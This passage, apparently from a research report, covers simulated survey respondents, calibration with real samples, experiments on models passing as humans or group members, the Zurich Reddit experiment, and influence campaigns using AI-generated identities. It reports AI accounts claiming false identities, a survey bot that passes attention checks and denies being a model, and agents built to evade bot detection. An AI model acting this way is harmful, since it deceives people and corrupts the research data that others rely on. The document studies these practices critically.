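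Second, the model's errors must not be related to whatever the researcher is studying. Suppose Democrats and Republicans each give $50 to a charity on average, and a model predicts $55 for Democrats and $45 for Republicans. Its overall average is right, but it has created a $10 difference between the parties. High accuracy does not rule this out. In a demonstration by Egami and colleagues, a model labelled 90 percent of items correctly, but an estimate based on its labels was off by about 30 percent. The 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value about 40 percent of the time instead of 95 percent.

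Simulated demographic groups are especially likely to fail the second condition. For example, models exaggerate the gap between parties. In Chen and colleagues' tests, errors of this kind led simulations to pick the wrong customer segments. The condition is also very hard to verify without collecting the human answers. Hullman and colleagues conclude that simulated answers cannot simply replace people's answers in confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis fixed in advance.

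Reproducing old experiments is weaker evidence that language models can stand in for human participants than the success rates suggest. Cui and colleagues reran 156 psychology and management studies with language models, which reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects. But the models also produced significant effects in up to 83 percent of the cases where the human studies had found none. A model that finds an effect almost everywhere will reproduce most published findings, whether or not it simulates people accurately. The replication rate also dropped from 77 to 42 percent in studies about socially sensitive topics such as race and gender.

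A stable result is also not necessarily correct. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a research blog's account of work by Jahn and colleagues, describes a survey on plant-based meat that the researchers repeated in three weekly waves. They generated 21 simulated datasets with three families of models and recruited three human samples for comparison. The simulations became good at reproducing their own earlier results, but not as good at reproducing the human results.

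Exploratory research doesn't have to meet the two conditions, because a human study follows and can expose the errors. A researcher might simulate fifty versions of an experiment and run the most promising one with real participants. This works best when the effects are large. Manning and colleagues simulated social situations such as bargaining over a mug, and the model got the direction of 10 out of 12 effects right. The two it got wrong were among the smaller effects, and most effects in social science are small. Models also often produce effects that people don't show, so many of the promising versions would fail with real participants.

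Testing a questionnaire is one of the safer uses of simulated respondents. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), describes running simulated respondents through a survey to find ambiguous wording and faulty branching, such as a question about children that appears to people who have none. The simulated respondents' opinions hardly need to be realistic for this. The report considers it riskier to fill gaps in real data with simulated answers, and riskiest to replace people altogether.

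### Correcting a simulation with real answers

Statistical calibration, which Choi and colleagues tried on their South Korean survey, keeps the simulation but uses a smaller human sample to measure its error. For example, a researcher who wants to know what share of a city supports a new tram line could simulate residents' answers, then survey a smaller number of real residents to estimate how far off the simulated share is.

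1. A model answers for 5,000 profiles that represent the city, and 60 percent of the simulated residents support the line.
2. The researcher interviews 200 real residents, of whom 48 percent support it.
3. The model answers for those same 200 people from their profiles, and predicts 58 percent support.
4. The model was 10 points too high for the people whose answers are known, so the researcher subtracts 10 from 60. The corrected estimate is 50 percent.

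The same sum can be written as 48 + (60 − 58), which shows what the simulation contributes. The estimate starts from the real 48 percent. The model's answers suggest that the 200 residents happen to be 2 points less keen on trams than the city as a whole, so the estimate rises by 2 points. If the model is 10 points too high for everybody, the error cancels out in the subtraction.

The method assumes that the 200 residents come from the same population as the 5,000 profiles, or that the researcher can reweight the sample to match that population. If the residents are volunteers from one neighbourhood, the measured error may not apply elsewhere. The researcher must also keep the residents' answers out of the model's training data.

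Whether the correction saves interviews depends on how well the model predicts individuals, not on whether its overall percentage is right. The table shows how many ordinary interviews would match the precision of the corrected estimate in this example. Because predicted and real support differ by 10 points, the model can be right about at most 90 percent of the 200 people.

| Residents whose answer the model predicts correctly | Interviews' worth, full correction | Interviews' worth, best weight |
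|---|---|---|
| 60% | 125 | 209 |
| 75% | 200 | 268 |
| 90% | 500 | 560 |

At 60 percent, the full correction makes the estimate less precise than the 200 interviews alone, because the model's scattered mistakes add noise. Multiplying the 2-point adjustment by λ, the weight in Choi and colleagues' formula, avoids this problem (last column), because λ is small when the model predicts people badly. In practice, the researcher has to estimate λ from the same 200 people, so the real gains would be somewhat less certain than they appear in the table.

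*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo et al., 2025) tested both versions with 100 real answers per question. The questions asked Americans what they had eaten the day before, whether they lived better than their parents had, and whether Supreme Court justices kept politics out of their decisions. The study used four small models and four ways of generating answers, including fine-tuning.

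Without correction, the four methods missed the true average by 35 to 86 percent. The full correction made the estimates much more accurate but reduced the effective number of interviews by 32 to 43 percent on average. With a tuned weight, the average error was 3 to 5 percent, and the 100 interviews had an effective number of 101 to 107, with a best single result of 114. The average weights were only 0.05 to 0.3, so the accuracy came mostly from the 100 real people.

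The gain was similarly small in a larger study. Broska and colleagues added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, and the combination was at most as informative as 11,275 human decisions alone. Better models may increase the gain, but people's inconsistency limits it, because it is hard for any method to predict the answers of someone who would answer differently next week.

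Correction is therefore most useful when each interview is expensive, the sample has to be small, and the model is known to predict individuals well on the subject being studied. In Krsteski and colleagues' tests, the gains from correction shrank as the number of real answers rose from 50 to 200. Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher with enough respondents to measure a model's error reliably would be just as satisfied with those respondents' answers alone. Often the researcher will be, although a 13 percent gain could matter in a costly health study.

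Researchers who combine fine-tuning with correction should not use all their real answers for fine-tuning. When Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 answers between the two, the error was lowest with 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction.

### Why small groups gain least

The 10-point error in the tram example is an average over 200 people, which can hide much larger errors for a few of them. Suppose 20 of them are recent immigrants, and the model overstates support by 28 points for them and by 8 points for the other 180, which averages out to 10. Subtracting 10 points from everyone leaves the estimate 2 points too low for most residents but still 18 points too high for the immigrants.

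The researcher could instead measure the error for immigrants separately, but 20 interviews give a margin of error of about plus or minus 22 points. If the model also predicts individual immigrants badly, the best weight to give its predictions for them is close to zero, and the simulation adds almost nothing. The only remedy is to interview more immigrants, which the researcher had hoped to avoid.

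In the diet study, Krsteski and colleagues corrected a fine-tuned model for the whole population, then checked its error for seven groups. The error fell for six of them, including Black and Mexican American participants. It rose from 4.6 to 7.3 percent for women, who made up about half the sample, so a correction that helps on average can make results worse for even a large group. The researchers warn that when a group contributes few real answers, the correction can reflect the majority and leave the group's errors in place or make them worse.

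Rothschild and colleagues suspect that the people who are most expensive to reach are generally the ones models simulate least accurately. If they are right, simulation is least reliable for the groups where it would save the most money.

### Speaking for others

Some critics would object even to an accurate simulation, drawing on philosophers who wrote before language models existed. Linda Alcoff's 1991 essay "The Problem of Speaking for Others" argues that a speaker's social position affects what their words mean and how people receive them, and that privileged people who speak for less privileged ones often reinforce their disadvantage, even with good intentions. Alcoff asked speakers to consider why they want to speak for others, whom they answer to and what effect their words will have, but did not rule out the practice altogether.

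Miranda Fricker uses the term "epistemic injustice" for wronging people as sources of knowledge, for instance by believing them less because of prejudice, or by never asking them. A council that simulates its immigrant residents instead of interviewing them could wrong them in the second way. The residents could not object to a misleading question, raise something the council had not thought of, or refuse to take part.

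Agnew and colleagues made a related argument about research in 2024. Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Human Research Participants?* reports that they reviewed 13 papers and reports and three commercial products that replaced participants with language models or proposed to. They concluded that the practice conflicts with the values of representing, including and understanding the people under study. Better models could in principle improve representation, but they cannot make a study inclusive if nobody from the group took part.

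Ordinary surveys also draw conclusions about people who weren't interviewed, but in a proper random sample every resident has a chance of being chosen, and those chosen answer for themselves.

A second objection to demographic prompting is that a prompt such as "Black woman" implies that the label comes with a fixed set of opinions and behaviour. Lin calls this identity essentialization. The prompt also lets the researcher decide which part of a person's identity matters, when the person might have chosen another.

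Lin recommends more detailed characters, such as a young entrepreneur from Atlanta who cares about sustainable fashion. But these details can be stereotypes too. "Atlanta" was one of the words that distinguished simulated Black people in Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' study. Details from a real person's interview would address this problem better, because that person chose what to talk about.

The usual argument for simulation is that it can sometimes spare people harm. Proposals that Agnew and colleagues reviewed included research on suicide, where questions might distress vulnerable participants. Matt Hodgkinson of the Committee on Publication Ethics told Scientific American that simulating participants in such research was "so incredibly risky", because a model's answers might not resemble those of the people it simulates and could mislead people designing treatments.

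The evidence supports Hodgkinson, since models' answers are especially uniform and positive on sensitive subjects. A simulation that makes suicidal people sound more hopeful and more alike than they are could hide what a clinician needs to know. The reply is much stronger for pilots that do not depend on what the simulated people feel. For example, researchers can use simulated respondents to check that every route through a questionnaire on suicide ends with a helpline number, even if the model misrepresents how suicidal people feel. This check could protect the real participants who come later.

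Even in a pilot study, simulated answers can replace those of real people in a harmful way. If simulated members of a group all answer a question alike, a researcher may drop the question as uninformative, and the real members will never get the chance to answer it differently.

The groups that models portray worst are not always the disadvantaged ones Alcoff had in mind. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the clearest case was White people. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that simulated samples in a Pew Research Center test were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. A companion report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that the simulated samples tended to exaggerate differences between groups and made some opinions look nearly universal.

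The objection about speaking for others holds even if models do not portray the least powerful groups worst, because a bad portrayal has different consequences for different groups. Most surveys include many White Americans and Republicans, so researchers can easily notice and correct a bad simulation of them. They are less likely to correct a bad simulation of a small group that surveys seldom reach.

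### Products and professional rules

Companies already sell simulated respondents, although the debate over their use continues. Simile, founded by three of the researchers behind the interview-based simulations, raised $100 million in February 2026. It raised another $200 million in July at a valuation of $2 billion (Dina, 2026, *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers*). The software company Qualtrics lets clients combine simulated and human panels on one platform, and the established pollster YouGov (2026) advertises its own digital twins. Political campaigns are another market. For *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviewed researchers about parties that hold focus groups with simulated voters.

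Buyers can easily misread the evidence behind such products. The Colgate-Palmolive method that reached about 90 percent of human reliability predicted what people say they would buy. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that nobody compared the predictions with actual purchases.

News readers may not realise that a poll is simulated. In March 2026 the news site Axios reported that 88 percent of Americans saw maternal mortality as a serious problem. The company Aaru had generated the respondents, which the release explained at the bottom, according to FiftyPlusOne. Pew has chosen not to simulate public opinion, its vice president Courtney Kennedy said in an interview summarised in *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026).

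In June 2026, AAPOR's members adopted rules for simulated data in *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026). The code reserves the words "participant" and "respondent" for human beings and tells researchers not to call AI-generated data a "poll" or "survey". Researchers who publish simulated answers must identify them as such and describe how they generated them. If a sample mixes real and simulated people, the description must state that not all were human and give the number who were. Researchers must also disclose at what stage and how a person checked the AI's output, or say that they do not know.

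The code does not ban simulation. Under the code, a company could publish Aaru's figure with a full description, as long as it did not call the result a poll. AAPOR sets no minimum accuracy for simulated answers, but it generally requires researchers to choose methods fit for their purpose and claim no more confidence than the data allow.

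## Experiments in which readers did not know the speaker was a model

Researchers who use a model to simulate Black men need to know what share of them oppose the Black Lives Matter movement. A fake account only has to pass as one Black man who opposes it, and some Black men do. A model that gets the share wrong could therefore be too inaccurate for research but still good enough to deceive readers.

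Readers can detect within-group flattening only by comparing many answers, not from a single message. A deceiver also benefits from picking the best of many posts. If one in ten would convince the audience, a batch of 16 will include at least one convincing post 81 percent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶), though the deceiver still has to recognise it. Readers outside the group may be especially easy to convince because they can only compare a post with their own idea of the group, and a caricature will look right to them if they share the model's stereotypes.

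On the other hand, a campaign needs many posts, and a model's posts tend to resemble each other, just as the simulated life stories repeated the same few plots. Members of the group may also notice mistakes that outsiders miss. Experiments have tested parts of this argument, but mostly with imitations of particular individuals or of people in general.

### Passing as human

A model has to pass as human before it can pass as a member of a demographic group. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had 126 psychology students and 158 paid participants from Prolific judge or take part in text conversations. Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then chose which one was human. The judges knew that one of the two was a machine, unlike forum readers, who usually don't know that a machine is taking part.

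Some models received a persona prompt describing an introverted 19-year-old who liked video games and internet culture. The table shows how often judges picked the machine over the real person. ELIZA is a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

| System | Persona prompt | Student judges | Prolific judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | 45% | 65% |
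| Llama 3.1 | No | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% |
| ELIZA | No | 18% | 27% |

Across both sets of judges, the persona prompt raised the rate at which they took GPT-4.5 for a human from 36 to 73 percent. But the prompt also told the model to write very short replies with some slang and no full stops, and not to claim wide knowledge. The style may have mattered more than the identity. The researchers had picked this prompt because it did best of five in an exploratory study, much as a deceiver would.

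The students were close in age to the character, so they are the closest to judges from the imitated group. They were harder to fool, which Jones and Bergen suggest is because they could check whether their partner knew the latest slang or the lunch spots on campus. However, the students also did better against ELIZA and GPT-4o, which had no persona. They may simply have found the real people easier to recognise, since those were fellow students. With the most convincing system, the students' advantage was only 6 points, which could be chance.

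Judges were most accurate when they wrote something strange or tried to override the model's instructions, which people who only read a discussion cannot do. In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024) showed 1,095 people two discussion threads each and asked them to mark the replies that bots had written. The bots were GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, playing characters based on research into political bots. Readers classified 42 percent of the replies correctly, and their main error was mistaking bots for people.

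That is worse than tossing a coin, but the result partly reflects how many bots readers expected. In the experiment that supplied the threads, bots wrote 2,566 of the 3,025 replies. If the selected threads had the same mix, a reader who labeled every reply as written by a bot would have been right about 85 percent of the time. The human writers were also playing assigned characters, which may have made them sound less natural.

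Readers felt less comfortable with replies they thought came from bots, but this gave them little protection because they failed to identify so many bots. Radivojevic and colleagues found that readers' ethnicity did not significantly predict their accuracy, but did not test whether readers judged characters from their own group more accurately.

### Judges who know the person

In Britain, readers found imitations of public figures more authentic than the figures' real answers. In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024) took questions from 30 episodes of the BBC debate programme *Question Time* and had ChatGPT answer as the politicians, journalists and other guests who had appeared on it. A cross-section of 948 people then rated real and imitated answers without knowing that AI had written some of them.

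When raters saw one answer at a time, the imitations scored 0.66 standard deviations higher for authenticity than the real answers. When raters saw the real and imitated answers side by side, the difference shrank to 0.22. A real answer scored 0.46 standard deviations lower when the researchers attributed it to a random public figure, so raters paid some attention to the speaker.

Raters also judged about half of the imitated answers to differ in content from the real ones, but whether an answer differed had almost no relationship with how authentic they rated it. A voter could therefore believe that a politician made a statement they never made.

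The comparison was uneven because the guests had spoken live on television, while ChatGPT had produced tidy prose. ChatGPT's answers scored more than one standard deviation higher for coherence, and raters may have confused a well-organised answer with an authentic one. Raters who knew a speaker well gave similar scores, but there were too few of them to show a significant difference either way.

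The imitations rarely contained phrases such as "I think", and they repeated more words from the question than real answers did. Readers missed these signs, but in preliminary work by Herbold and colleagues, software sorted real answers from imitations with 89 percent accuracy. This supports the idea that repetition can expose a model if someone compares enough text.

Friends may be harder to fool than the public. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used ten years of private messages from one volunteer to build five simulations based on a small open-weight model. Judges ranked the volunteer's real reply to a question and the five simulated replies by how likely each was to be real. Seven judges had been the volunteer's friends for at least three years, and five were strangers who had read a short profile.

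The strangers preferred replies from one simulation, an ordinary chat model that could look up old messages, over the volunteer's own. The friends chose the volunteer's real replies most often and ranked simulations of this kind among the worst. They found simulations more convincing when the researchers had also trained the model on the volunteer's messages, which brought its style closer to the volunteer's.

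This result fits the argument's prediction that outsiders will prefer an imitation that insiders reject. But it comes from twelve judges and one volunteer, and other tests suggest that models can sometimes fool a person's friends. In *IMPersona* (2025), models imitated individuals in conversations with people who knew them. Claude passed as the person 25 percent of the time with only a prompt, while the best system, which had further training and a memory of the person's life, passed 44 percent of the time.

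Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, added human impostors for comparison. Each judge, a friend or colleague of one of the researchers, chatted with two players who both claimed to be that researcher. Judges picked the model as the real one over another friend in 7 of 10 rounds, and picked the actual researcher over the model in 13 of 20. Both results could be due to chance, so the study cannot show whether the model imitated the researcher better than friends did.

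People probably have less evidence for spotting an impersonator of their demographic group than for spotting an impersonator of a friend. A friend can catch a false memory or an opinion that the person doesn't hold. A Black reader doesn't know the memories or opinions of a stranger who claims to be Black, and knows that Black people disagree with each other. The reader may therefore have no reason to doubt a post unless it gets something wrong about the group itself.

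### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich tested AI-written arguments on people who did not know they were in an experiment. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a "delta".

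According to the researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post. Another model compared them in a knockout tournament, and a semi-automated account published the winner, usually within minutes. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports a total of more than 1,700 comments.

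The study randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received another model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the poster's Reddit history. In the community condition, the reply came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas.

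| Source of the comment | Comments that earned a delta | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | 17% | 12 to 23% |
| Personalised AI | 18% | 13 to 25% |
| Community-trained AI | 9% | 5 to 14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2 to 3% |

The AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. The personalised comments did better than 98 percent of the forum's experts, who had each earned at least 30 deltas before the study. The draft reports that the results held when the researchers accounted for how quickly the comments appeared.

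The comparison with people is less reliable than the comparison between conditions. Human users chose which posts to answer, and many probably put in less effort than a system that wrote 16 drafts. The researchers also excluded deleted posts, which left 478 of the 1,061. If people were more likely to delete posts after an unhelpful discussion, the AI's success rates would be too high. A delta shows only that someone publicly acknowledged changing their mind, not that the change lasted.

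The model trained on the forum's own comments earned about half as many deltas as the other two conditions, even though it should have sounded most like a successful member. This suggests that sounding like a member matters less for persuasion than making a good argument, but the other conditions used three different models, so style was not the only difference.

### False identities and the ethical outcome

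The forum's moderators told users about the experiment in late April 2025. Their announcement, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), lists some of the identities the accounts had claimed, including a male rape victim, a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. One comment gave a first-person account of being abused at 15.

The study cannot show whether these false identities persuaded anyone. None of its conditions varied the speaker's claimed identity, since personalisation used the reader's traits. The draft describes no step that assigned identities to the accounts, so the models presumably invented them to suit each post. A claim to be Black would then appear mostly in discussions of race, where people may be easier or harder to persuade. To measure the effect, the researchers would have had to publish the same argument with and without the claim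 on randomly chosen posts.

According to the draft, no user ever raised the concern that AI had written the comments. This is some evidence that repetition did not give the accounts away, but users may have had suspicions they did not voice. The moderators assured users that one of the forum's rules did not stop them from discussing the fake accounts in reply to the announcement, which suggests that users could not normally make such accusations freely. Reddit had also removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms of service before the announcement, though the moderators did not say in it how Reddit found them.

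The researchers had approval from a university ethics committee. They argued that telling users about the AI would have made the study impossible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The moderators replied that the approval covered arguments based on values, and that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. They also pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on its users.

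OpenAI's method could not show whether people in a live discussion would notice an AI. This gave the researchers a reason to hide the AI's authorship, but not to use false identities, whose effect they did not measure. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the information scientist Casey Fiesler called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether users would still trust that they were talking to people.

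The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter checks, including coordination with communities before future experiments. It initially told the moderators that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the study had produced important insights with minimal risk. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university later said it was investigating and that the results would not be published. Reddit's chief lawyer said the company was considering legal action.

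### A believable respondent in an unbelievable crowd

Surveys test more clearly the difference between simulating one believable person and simulating a group accurately. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that takes online surveys while posing as a person with a given age, sex, race, education, income and state. Westwood wanted each completed survey to look reasonable to a researcher and did not try to reproduce the population's response distributions.

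The program passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 standard attention checks, which survey companies use to catch bots and careless people. When asked to reveal whether it was a language model, it always gave the human answer. Its answers were also consistent with each other. Simulated people with higher incomes reported higher rents, and an 88-year-old with three children reported spending no time at children's sports events.

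The simulated respondents were much less convincing as a group. None under 30 owned a home, and none of any age agreed with either of two statements on a scale that measures desire for chaos in society. Any one of these answers would be normal, but a researcher who saw hundreds of them together could tell that something was wrong.

Mixing simulated respondents with real ones would hide how repetitive the simulated ones are. Suppose 30 percent of 1,000 young people own a home. If 50 of the 1,000, chosen at random, are replaced with simulated respondents who never own one, the figure falls to 28.5 percent. That drop is well within the usual margin of error of about 3 points. Repetition is therefore most likely to expose a deceiver whose accounts make up a large share of those being examined.

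Better checks can still catch such programs. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) tested a new set of checks on 211 people who took a survey in person, and only 2.4 percent failed. The checks also caught all six AI agents that outside experts built without seeing the survey. Another agent, whose designer knew the checks, escaped detection, but running it cost $6.23 per completed survey, and each survey paid $1.

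The successful checks tested for signs of software rather than whether respondents' opinions fit their claimed group. Checking opinions would risk excluding genuine members, since real groups contain people with unusual opinions.

On seven online platforms, between 6 and 41 percent of respondents failed the checks, though some may have been people who pasted in text or looked up answers. A study by Prolific found much less AI use. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that Prolific's tool flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16 percent of 400 from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Prolific has an interest in reassuring its customers, and Westwood objects that outsiders cannot examine the tool. However, Zhang and colleagues also found the most failures on Mechanical Turk and the fewest on Prolific, where the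 rate did not differ significantly from the rate among people tested in person.

Even a few undetected programs could skew a survey's results if their answers are biased in the same direction. When Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, respondents who failed the checks approved of it much more than the others. Including them made the average rating on Mechanical Turk more than double that of people tested in person. The difference was no longer significant after the researchers removed them.

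### Does the claimed group matter?

Several experiments have varied what readers believe about an author, but not the author's demographic group. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared chatbots that said they were human with chatbots that said they were AI. The two were equally persuasive (a difference of 0.00 points on the study's scale, with a standard error of 0.033), and there was still no significant difference five weeks later.

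*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reached a similar result with arguments about four policies. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some were told that a human policy expert wrote it, and some were told nothing about the author. The AI label did not make the message less persuasive.

Claims of authority may matter more. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, describes a study in which participants rated messages as more trustworthy and persuasive when they were labeled as coming from doctors or the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rather than AI, regardless of who had written them.

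These experiments don't settle whether claiming to belong to a group makes a message more persuasive. Readers can assess an argument about tax policy without knowing who wrote it. But when someone writes, "I'm a Black man and the movement doesn't speak for me", the writer's identity is part of the evidence. If the writer is not a Black man, the statement gives readers no reason to change their minds. A false identity might therefore increase the persuasiveness of personal testimony much more than that of a policy argument.

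In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), GPT-4.1 took on a partisan identity and either agreed or disagreed with the participant's opinion. This comes closer to testing group identity, but the study is about reducing polarisation between parties rather than whether people take a model for a real Democrat or Republican. The Black Americans who rated dialect in Sandoval and colleagues' study judged whether text sounded like their own group without knowing its source, but no one outside the group rated the same text for comparison.

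No published experiment appears to have compared how members of a group and outsiders judge a model that poses as a member. Such a study would need texts by real members, by outsiders imitating them and by models. Members and outsiders would each read some of the texts, a random half of which would include a claim to belong to the group. They would then report who they thought had written each text and whether it had changed their minds.

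If the argument about outsiders is right, outsiders should accept the models' texts as genuine more often than members do, and perhaps prefer them to members' own writing. Some readers should also see one post and others a long series from the same model, to find out how soon repetition reveals that a model wrote them. Wang and colleagues have already collected suitable texts by members and imitators of 16 groups, so much of the material exists.

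## Covert impersonation of groups in practice, and the responses to it

Covert impersonation means using AI to pose as a member of a group without telling the audience. People posed this way without AI years before language models were capable of it, and the best data on how audiences react come from that period.

### Russian accounts posing as Black Americans

The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg funded by the Russian government, ran Twitter accounts in the names of invented Americans before, during and after the 2016 presidential election. Its employees controlled some by hand and automated others. *Black trolls matter* (Freelon, Bossetta and colleagues, 2022) analysed 5.2 million of the agency's tweets. Earlier researchers had grouped the accounts posing as Black activists with other left-leaning ones. Freelon and colleagues separated them by reading each account's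 name, description and five of its tweets.

The table counts retweets, likes and replies together as reactions.

| Claimed identity | Accounts | Reactions | Reactions per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 400 | 25.0 million | about 62,000 |
| Black | 107 | 22.7 million | about 212,000 |
| Other left-leaning | 111 | 4.6 million | about 41,000 |

The Black-presenting accounts posted just over a third as many tweets as the conservative ones but received almost as many reactions, or about two and a half times as many per tweet. About 73 percent of their tweets got at least one retweet, while no other type of account reached 50 percent. They still drew the most engagement after the researchers controlled for other differences between tweets, such as the use of images and links.

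The agency's other accounts supplied well under 1 percent of the retweets and replies that the Black-presenting accounts received, so the agency did little to inflate these figures itself. Some of the other retweets and replies may have come from bots run by other people.

The reason these accounts did so well is less clear. They probably wrote about different subjects from the other accounts, and a post about police violence may attract attention no matter who appears to have written it.

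We also can't tell from the figures whether the accounts fooled Black readers, because the race of the people who reacted is unknown. In *Russian Twitter disinformation campaigns reach across the American political spectrum* (2020), Freelon and Lokot found that most people who replied to the agency's accounts shared the politics those accounts displayed. This suggests that the accounts reached the audiences they imitated, but doesn't prove it.

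A foreign company therefore won a large audience for false Black identities without using a language model. Models may make such work cheaper and remove mistakes in the English.

### Invented Black women on video

SNAP, the American food assistance programme, serves about 42 million people. When a government shutdown interrupted its payments in late 2025, AI-generated videos of supposed recipients began to spread. Most showed Black women arguing with shop staff, stealing groceries or boasting about living on benefits, according to *Fake AI-Generated Videos Perpetuate Stereotypes About SNAP Recipients*, a bulletin from the health policy organisation KFF. Several gathered millions of views within days. Greene (2026), in *AI Accounts Are Inventing Fake Black History and Teaching It to Millions*, points out that white Americans are the largest group of recipients, at 37 percent.

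In one video, a woman in Atlanta told a reporter that she sold $2,000 of SNAP benefits each month for $1,200. Duke (2025), in *Video of Atlanta Lady Saying She Sells Her $2,000 In SNAP*, traced it to a TikTok account that described all its content as AI-generated. Other videos misled Fox News Digital, which reported on October 31, 2025 that SNAP recipients were threatening to ransack stores. It later rewrote the article to say that the videos were fake, according to TheWrap's *Fox News Digital Falls for AI Videos of Fake SNAP Beneficiaries’ Complaints*.

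The videos' effect on opinion is uncertain. Axios' *Racist AI fakes are now a business* (2025) reports that they seemed to turn some commenters against SNAP, but those commenters' earlier views are unknown, and people who already disliked the programme may have been the most likely to comment. Knowing that a video was fake did not stop one user from encouraging others to share it, because it matched the user's existing views about fraud.

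Greene reports that users made the videos with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. A language model may or may not have written the lines, but the women on screen were caricatures either way. The videos did not have to be realistic about how SNAP recipients speak or behave; they only had to match what viewers already believed about Black women on benefits. This supports the argument that a stereotype can help a deceiver whose audience is outside the group.

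Other impersonators wanted money. In March 2026, TikTok banned around 20 accounts that used sexualised, AI-generated Black women to promote explicit content without disclosing that the women were artificial. The BBC and Riddance, an organisation that detects AI video, had investigated the accounts, according to the OECD's *TikTok and Instagram Ban Accounts for Unlabeled, Exploitative AI-Generated Black Female Avatars* (2026). Digital Humanities Now's *AI Blackface*, which summarises a joint investigation, reports more than 100 such accounts, run from 34 countries.

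A separate investigation by Glamour, described in the magazine Black Enterprise, found that the creators often copied features and mannerisms from real Black women's posts. Some then exaggerated the bodies or made the skin unnaturally dark. This visual caricature resembles the way models overuse a group's marked words in text.

A third kind of account appealed to sympathy. Shopifreaks' *The Verge investigation finds AI generated Black avatars selling Shein dropship products* (2026) describes dozens of TikTok accounts whose AI characters, often Black women, posed as struggling small-business owners and cried on camera. One sold belt buckles for about $40, roughly four times their price elsewhere. Its most popular video had 6.5 million views, many from people who wanted to support a Black-owned business. Because the group identity was part of what customers were paying for, the deception is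 easier to link to a harm than in the political cases.

Researchers use the term "digital blackface" for people who are not Black presenting themselves as Black online, and Freelon and colleagues apply it to the Russian accounts too. The Russian accounts seem to have reached people who sympathised with Black activists, and the belt-buckle seller certainly relied on such people, but the SNAP videos appealed to viewers who thought badly of the women in them.

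### Stolen faces and Canadian politics

Besides misrepresenting a group through an invented woman, videos can misrepresent real individuals. *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) documents a network of 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that misrepresented real people to influence, or at least reach, Canadians. Between August 7 and November 4, 2026, the accounts posted 3,201 videos, which received 22.1 million plays.

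In June 2026, the American content creator Ashley Hetherington posted a video about dating as a Christian. In October, an Instagram account named Raven used 21 seconds of it in a video about Canadian job losses, American tariffs and a referendum in Alberta. Hetherington's hair, eyes and hands moved exactly as in the original, but AI had replaced her voice and redrawn her mouth.

The account used another name, so viewers were probably not supposed to recognise Hetherington. The stolen face made the speaker seem like an ordinary person who cared about Canada. The network therefore stole an individual's likeness and also made a vaguer claim about who was speaking. Language models played a smaller part, often writing the scripts.

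The most-played story was a fabricated "48-hour ultimatum" from Donald Trump, which accounted for 5.1 million of the 22.1 million plays. The network's purpose is unclear, because it had no visible way of making money and did not push a consistent message. In one video, the creator Andrei Jikh appeared to say that Canada's economy was collapsing, and in another that Canada was building a future without the United States. The posting times did not match North American hours, and some accounts had Chinese-language settings or were registered in China, but Steel does not name an operator.

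The network had few followers relative to its views. Its TikTok accounts had about 16,000 followers registered in Canada and 14,500 in the United States. Most viewers probably saw a single video in their feed and knew nothing else about the account.

### Invented journalists and researchers

The text operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 relied on professional identities. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes one campaign run from Russia and another from Iran.

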